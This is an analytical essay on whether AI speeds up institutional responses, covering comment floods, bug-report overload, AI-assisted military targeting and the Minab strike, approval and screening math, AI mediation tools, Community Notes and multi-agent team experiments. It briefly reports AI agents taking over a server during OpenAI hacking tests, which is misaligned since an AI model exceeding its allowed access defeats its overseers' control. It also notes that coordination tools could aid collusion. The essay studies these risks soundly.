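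Broughel applies George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market to public comments on proposed rules. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. A detailed comment used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer, so an agency could assume that the sender had something at stake. If anyone can produce one for almost nothing, officials will discount them all, and the people who know something will stop writing.

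Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, focus instead on the limited time of officials, who often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. They argue, without measuring the effect, that each sender gains attention by sending more, which slows the channel for everyone. Their example predates generative AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many records requests to Maricopa County, Arizona, that staff had to leave election work to answer them. Broughel's example also predates generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

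More recent cases are easier to link to AI. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to curb sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5, though it is unclear whether the comments changed any votes. The Los Angeles Times reported the following year that an AI-powered campaign platform had produced the comments, and that some supposed senders contacted by agency staff denied writing them.

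The best numbers come from software maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after widely used programs. Daniel Stenberg leads the curl project, whose code moves data in billions of devices. The project used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. More than 15% of the reports were correct in earlier years, but fewer than 5% were in 2025, when Stenberg judged about a fifth of them to be AI-written junk. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about 20 hours to about 60. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026.

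Willy Tarreau, who helps to handle security reports for the Linux operating system, wrote in spring 2026 that they had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Several people had also begun to report the same flaw, apparently after finding it with similar AI tools. Here AI shortened the time to notice a problem, as supporters of pluralist networks would predict. But a maintainer still had to confirm each report and accept a repair, and the duplicates added work without revealing more flaws.

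The evidence is thinner for courts and records offices. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions that mention invented citations or similar errors from AI. The list had several hundred entries by the end of 2025, but it includes only errors that judges noticed, so it doesn't show how many filings AI helped to write or how long they delayed other cases. US federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests for records in the 2024 fiscal year, a quarter more than the year before, and their backlog grew by a third to about 267,000. Many of those requests come from people seeking their own immigration files, and the statistics don't show who used AI.

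### Whether the receivers can keep up

Agencies also have AI. At the speed and price of the water review, Consult could sort a million replies in 40 hours for £4,800. Checking every reply at the Scottish reviewers' pace would take about 6,400 hours, or almost four years for one person. So agencies can keep up if officials trust the sorting and check only a sample. The Scottish reviewers said they wanted to do this but weren't yet confident enough.

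Sorting by theme doesn't protect against a flood of replies, though. Consult ranks themes by how often they appear, so whoever sends the most replies moves their themes up the ranking. The tool also often missed points that did not fit its list, labelling 47 replies as raising some "other" point, while the reviewers used that label 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were slips or marked replies that were merely negative, and most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that the tool had shortened too far. Still, a new danger is likely to appear in a single odd reply, which a system that counts themes will tend to drop.

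Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that any automatic filter determines who gets a hearing, since a strict one blocks real citizens and a loose one lets the flood through. Software that detects AI-written text fails after light editing, and many people use AI to express sincere views. Agencies may then charge fees or require complicated forms, which hurts people with little money or time. The researchers prefer systems in which participants vote on short statements instead of submitting text. Such systems are harder to flood, but they work only if organizers can verify that each participant is a real person.

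Bug reports and lawsuits are harder to handle in bulk than consultation replies because each one needs its own answer. AI can prepare some of them. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 planted software flaws and repaired 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average. A maintainer would still need to decide whether to accept such a repair in a program that millions of people rely on. As their inbox fills, the wait for that decision grows much faster than the number of reports, according to the queue formula given earlier.

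### Time and output

The British figures give a range for the central authority in the 30-day example. If officials save 6% of their time on analysis and drafting, that work takes 8.5 days instead of 9, and the whole response takes 29.5. If they did all of that work about 3.3 times as fast, the speedup Copilot's users got when summarizing reports, the response would take 23.7 days. Only bulk reading, as in the water review, has approached or exceeded the tenfold gain the example assumed. So the authority has gained some time, mostly on reading and on paperwork that follows a decision its leaders have already made.

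People who find software flaws have gained time too, and probably more of it, because they notice real problems sooner and can report them without anyone's permission. Those who must act on the reports have gained much less. If campaigners send an agency 20,000 machine-written comments and the agency sends back 20,000 machine-written replies, both have produced more text and the campaigners have gained some influence at most, but neither side is closer to a decision.

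## Approval: who signs, and whether a machine may

In the 30-day example, approval took the central authority 5 days. Once AI had sped up everything else tenfold, those 5 days made up two-thirds of the response. Software can prepare the document, but the person who signs it is responsible for the result. A minister may lose her job over a bad order, so she has a reason to read it before signing, even when the draft arrives quickly.

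An organization can't pass that responsibility to a machine. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed.

Governments have so far been cautious too. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in 2025, but Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* quotes an IT specialist who calls it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". China's "smart courts" give judges AI-generated case analyses and recommended outcomes, but the Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may not decide in place of a judge.

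### Delays that lawmakers chose

Part of the wait for approval is deliberate. In the United States, agencies normally give the public about 60 days to comment on a major rule, and the rule can't take effect until 60 days after publication. An agency that drafted its rule in the 30 days the Department of Transportation has promised would still have to wait about 120 more. People affected by the rule use that time to find errors and object. AI may help them do so sooner. If it does, legislators could shorten the periods without weakening the protection, but an agency can't shorten them just by reading faster.

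Hearings, court review and second signatures also cause delay on purpose. Rulers, elected governments and companies differ in which of these they can skip.

| Source of delay | Autocrat | Democratic executive | Private firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | Can waive | Can waive where the law allows, as in some emergencies | Has few such duties |
| Hearings | Can waive | Can sometimes act first and hold them later | Has few such duties |
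| Judicial review | Can override | Cannot waive | Cannot waive |
| Second signature | Can waive, at some risk | Can waive among its own staff, but not where the law requires one | Can waive its own rules |

Autocrats often add approvals out of distrust. Chinese military units have a political commissar alongside the commander, and the two share responsibility for orders. Lower-level officials also wait for permission. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television in January 2020 that a local government could release information about the outbreak only after being authorized.

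A democratic executive that skips a procedural delay may later lose in court. In November 2021 the Biden administration used an emergency power to skip the usual comment period and require large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. An appeals court suspended the rule a day after publication, and the Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later. Export controls are largely exempt from notice-and-comment requirements and from ordinary court review, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could act on Fable 5 within a day.

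A private firm can often approve its own actions fastest. OpenAI needed no outside permission to restart its hacking tests on July 7, 2026, two days after its staff shut down a server that its agents had taken over. Some of the fastest approvers therefore belong to pluralist networks, though each can approve only its own actions.

### From sensor to strike

The US military has tried to speed up everything around an approval while leaving the approval to a person. Its Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, helps staff find targets and plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, follows a target through it:

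1. The system collects satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports. In 2024 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition software marks a possible target with a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
4. A user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the result.

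A commander has to approve a strike before the order is given. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a workflow in which the request passes up the chain of command inside the software. The language model in the system, Anthropic's Claude, also ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The commander can therefore approve a strike after reading a justification that the model wrote.

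Most of the time saved is in collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, says that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting instantly, the same staff could analyse about 33 times as much. In exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps was not under fire in the exercises, so this comparison probably overstates the software's effect.

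The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total for the 2026 war with Iran at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) gives more than 13,000 for the same period. That averages about 340 a day, but there were more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

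Savage Minds gives a much higher figure, citing an official's statement in Wired that output rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to more than 5,000. US forces cannot have struck that many a day, since three days at that rate would exceed the total for the whole war. The number may describe capacity. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models a further five times. Together, those gains would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000.

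Faster targeting also does not speed up other steps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that the routine cycle for planning air sorties still takes 72 hours, partly because the necessary data are in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

### How long the human check took

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote during the Iran war that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not say how long those decisions took, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a figure. *AI-enabled war on Iran*, an opinion column in the Pakistan Observer, arrives at 45 seconds by dividing an hour by 80 targets per officer. That rate seems to come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report, in which one targeting officer put his limit at 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.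 The report predates the Iran war, and agreeing that something is a target is only one part of approving a strike.

The strike totals are also inconclusive. Ten officers working twelve hours each could have spent about seven minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, and staff had prepared many of those targets before the war began.

Even so, judging by the officer's figures, a person's check seems to speed up far less than the work around it. His rate rose 2.7 times, while the staff needed for the whole process fell a hundredfold. In the 30-day example, making approval 2.7 times faster cuts the central authority's approval time from 5 days to 1.9. If every other step is already ten times faster, its whole response falls from 7.5 days to 4.4. The network's response time falls by a larger share, because every member has its own approval to shorten. It drops from 5.3 days to 2.6 with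 a quorum of six, and from 16.7 to 7.6 with a quorum of ten.

US policy leaves some room for a machine to act without a human approving each target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Since the 1980s, Aegis and Patriot air defences have been able to fire at incoming missiles automatically once operators switch that mode on. A human decides in advance because nobody could approve each shot in time. Governments could authorize responses to an AI emergency the same way.

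A supplier can also try to insist on human approval. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, but SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had meanwhile agreed to supply models for classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal at most delayed the government.

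### The school at Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, and other counts run as high as about 175. Most of the dead were children. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the details come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central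 Command staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has reportedly found some anomalies.

As a second check in such cases, the military had teams that study where civilians are and suggest safer options, but none of their members reviewed the site. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. By cutting staff, the executive had in effect removed this check without needing to change the law.

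Former military officials blame people for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones. If so, more time with the same record would not have saved the school. Reviewers needed to look at other evidence, and a process that takes minutes leaves less opportunity to do so. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that view from retired general David Petraeus, but AI's part in the recommendation remains unresolved.

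One strike can't show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Stanley expects people and machines that check each other to make fewer mistakes in the long run.

More proposed targets lead to more mistaken strikes, even if reviewers are just as careful. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those. At 100 targets a day, they approve one mistaken strike every five days. At 1,000 a day, they approve two a day. If haste cuts the share they catch to 50%, they approve five a day.

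The speed did not bring a clear victory either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region almost nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Experiments suggest that haste only partly explains why people accept wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate to follow wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make them rely more heavily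 on the wrong advice when it happened.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of AI training. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases, or more than twelve minutes each. One group saw sound recommendations from a language model, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the first. A targeting officer with 45 seconds may well do worse, since these doctors had more time and were trained to expect mistakes.

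The effort of objecting also affects what people approve. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In many offices, an official can likewise approve a draft with one click but has to write a memo to reject it.

None of these participants were soldiers or ministers, who might fear blame and so check more carefully. Still, the results are a reason to distrust claims that approval itself has become faster. An official who used to spend a day on a file and now accepts the software's recommendation in a minute may have stopped checking, in which case the authority has dropped the review without announcing it.

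### One signature or two

A second signature takes time but catches errors. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where everyone must approve a proposal, with polyarchies, where any one person can. Its model can be used to calculate the share of good and bad proposals that pass under each. Suppose each screener passes 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If two screeners must both approve, 64% of good proposals pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If either can approve, a proposal fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good proposals pass (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

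Suppose AI then improves each screener to 95% and 5%.

| Approval rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One screener, no AI | 80% | 30% |
| Both must approve, no AI | 64% | 9% |
| Either can approve, no AI | 96% | 51% |
| One screener with AI | 95% | 5% |
| Both must approve, with AI | 90% | 0.25% |
| Either can approve, with AI | 99.8% | 9.75% |

Better screening helps both structures, but the polyarchy still lets through 39 times as many bad proposals as the hierarchy. The gap widens with more members. If any one of ten members can approve a proposal alone, 40% of bad proposals get through even with AI, because one mistaken approval is enough.

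One screener with AI also does better on both counts than two without it. If reviews happen one after another and take 5 days each, an authority could drop the second signature, save 5 days and still make fewer mistakes. This is probably the best argument for letting AI shorten approval, but it depends on the screener reaching 95% and 5%. The experiments above show that people with AI can do worse than the AI's average accuracy suggests.

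The better rule depends on the stakes. Write a and b for the chances that a screener passes a good and a bad proposal, g for the share of proposals that are good, B for the gain from a good one and L for the loss from a bad one. Letting either screener approve is better when

g × B × a(1 − a) > (1 − g) × L × b(1 − b)

If half of all proposals are good, then without AI the polyarchy does better when a good proposal gains at least 1.3 times what a bad one loses. With AI, the gain need only equal the loss. This slight shift in the polyarchy's favour is far too small to change the answer for a proposal to publish a dangerous model, where the loss could be a hundred times the gain.

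For a proposal to stop a danger, the worse error is to reject a good one. Without AI, the hierarchy rejects 36% of good proposals and the polyarchy 4%. With AI, these rates fall to almost 10% and 0.25%. The polyarchy is also quicker, because most good proposals that pass need only one review there. At 5 days per review, a good proposal that passes takes 10 days in the hierarchy and an average of 5.8 in the polyarchy, or 5.2 with AI. A network whose members can each block an attack on their own systems gets both advantages. But if the response has to bind everyone, a false alarm by any one member would bind the whole network.

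These figures assume that the screeners err independently. If both rely on the same model, as the watchers in the earlier example did, they will often make the same mistake. Suppose they make the same judgment in half of cases and judge independently in the rest. Two approvals then pass 2.6% of bad proposals, over ten times the 0.25% in the table. If they always make the same judgment, the second approval stops no additional bad proposals and still takes 5 days. Shared records have the same effect. At Minab, a second officer reading the same database would probably have approved the strike as well, whereas a specialist in civilian harm with her own maps of the area might have found the school.

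## Agreement and joint action among independent actors

Ten AI developers that want to withhold a dangerous kind of model need a common written agreement and some assurance that everyone is keeping to it, because any one of them can undo the others' restraint by publishing. A central authority can instead issue an order and punish those who disobey. The quorum formula used earlier leaves out the work of reaching and monitoring an agreement, since it assumes that each actor already knows what to do and only needs time to do it.

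### The cost of links

If ten actors all deal with one another directly, each has nine others to write to, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 one-way links. In general, n actors need up to n(n − 1) one-way links. If they all deal with a hub instead, n two-way links are enough. For 100 actors, that means up to 9,900 one-way links without a hub and 100 two-way links with one.

Extra links always take more effort, but not always more time. Suppose every pair of actors needs a one-hour call. Ten actors then need 45 calls, but five pairs can talk at once, so a good schedule finishes in nine hours. A hub that calls each actor in turn needs ten hours. The network finishes slightly sooner but uses 90 hours of staff time, compared with 20 for the hub. The hub is much faster only if it can take several calls at once, which software can do easily.

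A mediator, standards body or trade association can act as a network's hub, collecting every member's position and proposing a text without the power to impose it. The network then needs fewer links, and its members still decide for themselves whether to approve the text. AI could therefore help a network either by running the hub or by giving each member an assistant that can talk with all the other members at once.

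### Software that bargains and checks

The research organization Forethought has described such tools in the most detail. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says that negotiators often miss deals that would suit everyone, especially when time is short, many parties are involved or the parties can't share information openly. All three conditions would probably apply in an AI emergency. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how particular tools might work.

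One tool would run a group discussion by interviewing 3 to 300 people separately and mapping where they agree and disagree. It would then circulate a summary with suggested next steps and revise this proposal in response to complaints until it has broad support. Because the interviews would run in parallel, the process need not take much longer with 300 people than with three.

Another would have AI delegates bargain for the parties. Each party tells its delegate what it wants, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator that can receive each side's secrets without passing them on. The delegates return with a proposed deal and an explanation of the trade-offs. They consult the people they represent on important points they are unsure about.

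A third tool would check compliance. Suppose one developer wants to prove to another that it has not trained a banned kind of model, without opening its files to them. Both hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor reads all the first developer's data, then reports its conclusions to both and states whether it had proper access. The auditor's operator then deletes the data. States could use similar software to verify compliance with an arms treaty without revealing the inspected data to each other.

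Forethought considers the discussion tool fairly feasible with current models. But it thinks high-stakes bargaining needs better security than anyone can now provide, and the most useful kinds of compliance checking need very high reliability. It also expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. The tools are therefore least ready for the agreements that would matter most in a fast takeoff.

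How much time AI tools could save depends on what takes up the time now. Suppose ten developers need four rounds to agree on a text. In each round, lawyers take 2 days to redraft and the companies' leaders take 3 days to consider the result, for a total of 20 days. If AI redrafts in an hour, the total falls to about 12 days. If the delegates also know their leaders well enough to discard drafts that any leader would reject, two rounds might be enough, and the total falls to about 6 days. Almost all of the remaining time is spent on approval by the companies' leaders.

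Mediation also works badly when the parties lie to the mediator, and Forethought accepts that they will sometimes gain by lying. Suppose two developers consider a joint safety test that costs $10 million and is worth $7 million to each of them. Both would gain by splitting the cost. But each hopes to pay less than half and tells the mediator that the test is worth only $4 million to it. However fast its software is, the mediator then compares a benefit of $8 million with a cost of $10 million and wrongly reports that no deal is possible.

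### Agreements against everyone else

Forethought notes that companies could use the same tools to fix prices and conspirators could use them to plan a coup, and it worries that AI companies might collude against the rest of society. It expects speeding up some of the tools to do more good than harm, partly because everyone else could use them to organize against such plots, but it considers the question open.

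Counting communication links gives some support to the hope that AI will help large groups coordinate against small conspiracies. Three conspirators need 6 one-way links, while 30 people who could stop them need 870. If AI reduces each link to a tenth of the effort, the larger group saves far more. But a conspiracy's main difficulty is usually trust, because each member fears that another will talk or cheat, and tools for confidential dealing and monitoring reduce that fear.

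Collusion could also slow a network's response. A network notices trouble quickly because some member usually has a reason to speak up. If five developers find the same flaw in their models and software helps them agree to keep it secret, that software has delayed the first warning.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of an AI mediator with real people came from Google DeepMind. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published results in *Science* for the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on contested questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. Another model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the winner. Members criticized the winning statement,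 and the system produced a new one.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and members' views moved closer together during the process. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the comparison may overstate the machine's advantage. The participants also had little to lose, because endorsing a statement did not require anyone to withdraw a product or give up revenue.

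Forethought points out that language models have had two years of progress since then, and that commercial facilitation services now exist. The social network X offers a better test of whether AI drafting speeds up agreement, because participants there choose their own disputes and their agreement has a public effect.

### Community Notes

Since 2021, volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) have written short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate the notes, and the public sees a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The software estimates each rater's leaning from past ratings, then scores a note on the support that remains after subtracting what comes from raters who lean its way. A note can therefore fail with fifty favorable ratings from one side. In practice, the quorum is about ten people from different sides.

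Most Community Notes never reach the agreement needed to appear. Olesya Razuvayevskaya and colleagues analysed 1.8 million notes in 2025 and found that only 11.5% did. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) puts the share for recent notes at 9.0% when people wrote them and 14.1% when AI did.

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes on September 2, 2025. Anyone can now connect software that proposes notes, but people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown per day has since risen by 86%. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are assessing their own product, although the ratings data are public.

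Their own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes that the public saw in June 2026 but used only 22% of all ratings. Per published note, it needed about a quarter as many ratings as all other writers did, partly because it predicts which posts are likely to get an accepted note and withdraws its notes when early ratings are poor. This is a gain for the network because raters' time limits how many notes can appear.

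X also protects raters from a flood of machine-written notes. An AI writer has to pass quality checks before anyone rates its notes, and its daily limit depends on its record. The limit is 50 notes if its accepted notes outnumber its rejected ones by 10% of all the notes it submitted, and 500 if the margin is 20%. Los Angeles' air-quality agency had no comparable defence against its flood of comments.

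### Whether notes appear sooner

The published delays before and after September 2025 can't be compared directly because the earlier figure is an average and the later ones are medians. For the earlier period, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues give an average of 65.7 hours between a post and its note. For the later period, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, gives a median of 5.9 hours for human notes and 7.4 for AI notes. If nine notes appear after 6 hours and one after 600, the median is 6 hours but the average is about 65. The drop from 65.7 hours to 5.9 is therefore not evidence that AI made the system faster.

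The field test compares two kinds of note from the same period, and the difference of an hour and a half could be due to chance. When the researchers kept only notes that a person and the AI had written on the same post at about the same time, the AI's notes appeared sooner, after a median of 4.6 hours, but this comparison covers only a small part of the sample.

On posts where other writers also proposed notes, SpaceXAI's writer proposed first 60% of the time. Among the posts that ended up with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI. Without AI, some of these posts would have had no note, and others would have got one later from a person. Earlier drafts probably led to some notes being published sooner, though nobody seems to have measured how much sooner.

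A delay of a few hours matters because posts spread early. If a post gets half its views in the first six hours and half of the rest in each six hours after that, a note that appears after 5.9 hours misses 49% of the views, and one that appears after 7.4 hours misses 57%. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, but a note doesn't undo earlier reposts.

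X's users can get a much faster answer by asking Grok, the company's chatbot, whether a post is true. That answer comes from a single model and doesn't need approval from anyone who disagrees with it. The slower process of approving notes has some advantage in quality. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

### Drafts that improve while agreement waits

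In February 2026, X launched Collaborative Notes, a closer equivalent of the Habermas Machine. An experienced volunteer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 2026, covering 10,600 posts.

The revisions improved the notes. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim helped most, and notes that went through more rounds improved more. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were shown, a far smaller share than for notes written by people or AI alone. Collaborative notes also took longer to reach a verdict.

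De and colleagues blame a shortage of ratings. The volunteers gave 211,850 ratings and suggestions, about 20 per post but only 11 per version. X treats each revised version as a new note, so support apparently has to build up again after every change. If ten ratings take two hours to arrive, a note that goes through three versions needs six hours, even if Grok rewrites it in a minute. A pact among developers would face the same delay if each company's board had to approve every new draft.

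Collaborative notes mostly deal with posts that attract no other notes. These may be harder cases, so the notes' low success rate doesn't prove that the method is worse. The low rate does show that easy redrafting can use up the attention of the people who have to agree.

Letting AI models rate the notes too would remove most of the wait. But AI raters, like AI watchers, could make the same mistakes as one another, and requiring agreement between people from different sides would then be much less useful. The supply of notes is already concentrated. Of 65 accounts that applied to run AI writers, 32 published notes and 19 were still active in June 2026, and some of those belonged to SpaceXAI.

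### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can also compare central and peer-to-peer arrangements directly by giving the same task to differently organized teams of AI agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations, using nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks. Every team got the same total computation as a single agent working alone.

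In one arrangement, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, they debated as peers before settling on an answer. In a third, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked it. The table compares each team's success rate with that of a single agent.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Web browsing | Sequential planning | Success on all six sets | Turns per task |
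|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | baseline | baseline | baseline | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents | +57% | −35% | −70% | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peers | +74.5% | +9.2% | −41.5% | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Central coordinator | +80.8% | +0.2% | −50.3% | 46.3% | 27.7 |

Central coordination raised the share of financial tasks solved by 80.8%, from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1%, but a team of peers came close at 60.9%. Financial analysis suits any kind of team because it splits into parts. For example, one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings.

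The planning tasks came from the video game Minecraft, where a player has to take steps in a fixed order. A single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The coordinated team gave the recipe to one agent and the list of materials to another, although the jobs didn't need to be split. All the teams did worse than a single agent, including a hybrid with a coordinator and contact between peers, which did 39% worse.

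Responding to a danger involves some work that can be divided and some that must be done in sequence. Several people can study a faulty model at once, but they can't repair it before they know what is wrong. On this evidence, dividing the analysis among several agents should help both central authorities and pluralist networks, and neither has a clear advantage overall.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents, 7.8-fold among peers and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' mistakes caused, based on records of what they wrote. Separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63% of tasks compared with 53%. Checking by a coordinator does seem to contain mistakes, and checking by peers seems to help less. But the error figure did not help predict which teams succeeded once the researchers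 took other differences into account.

The experiment measured success but not time. The number of turns roughly indicates the work done, but agents can take turns simultaneously, so 27 turns need not take almost four times as long as 7. The coordinator's smaller number of links also saved little, because the teams had at most four agents, and four peers need only 12 one-way links.

### What dividing the work costs

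Mieczkowski and colleagues timed teams of one to five identical agents on twenty connected programming jobs. In one experiment, the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, and the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. In the other, the agents divided the work themselves, and the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed.

The self-organizing teams lost time when agents edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's finished work, or started a job before the parts it depended on existed. The median self-organizing team failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. The self-organizing teams also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked without completing anything.

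Teams whose agents could pick up one another's unfinished jobs coped better with slow members, though. Their slowest agent typically finished 1.4 seconds behind the average in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with fixed assignments, where everyone had to wait for the slowest agent. A network that needs every member to act also has to wait for its slowest member.

The comparison favours the central arrangement because it leaves out the time needed to assign jobs. The researchers knew all twenty jobs and how they depended on one another before the clock started, but a real coordinator would have to work this out first. At the median speeds, a project that takes a single agent an hour would take a team with assigned jobs 44 minutes and a self-organizing team 68. The central team would lose its lead if its coordinator needed more than 24 minutes to understand the project and divide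 it up. For a new kind of danger, working out what has to be done may well take longer than any other part of the response.

### Larger teams with scattered information

Five agents put little strain on either arrangement. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to 100. It split the data for each problem among the agents, so that none could solve it alone, and let them choose whom to contact. The 1,620 experiments covered 30 problems and three open-weight models.

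Success fell steadily as teams grew. With the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, an average of 61.2% of agents ended with the right answer in teams of two, 39.9% in teams of ten and 18.1% in teams of 100. On problems where every agent's answer could depend on everyone else's data, such as sorting a scattered list, no agent in a team of 50 or more got the right answer.

The amount of data grew with the team, so coordination does not explain all of this decline. Liu and colleagues also tested a single agent with all the data. On the simplest problems, with ten agents' worth of data, a single agent using the model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 76.7% of the time, while a team of ten succeeded 51.3% of the time. With 100 agents' worth, the single agent succeeded 20% of the time and the team 10%. The single agent did better than the team in both cases, but it too usually failed when there was too much to read.

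The agents were good at contacting one another but poor at using what they heard. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of the 100 members. In another, 100 agents talked a great deal but ended with 12 different answers.

Some teams organized themselves around a leader without being told to. On simple problems, such as finding the largest number, this worked well because the leader only had to compare one number from each member. On the hardest problems, the leader became overwhelmed, and having one made the team perform worse. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, in which central ownership is less beneficial when headquarters has little processing capacity.

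These results also suggest that a hundred AI agents working for a hundred institutions might not reach a common view unaided. But the three models date from 2025, and the agents had to invent their own procedure each time. Institutions usually already have one, such as a committee, a deadline or a rule about who speaks last.

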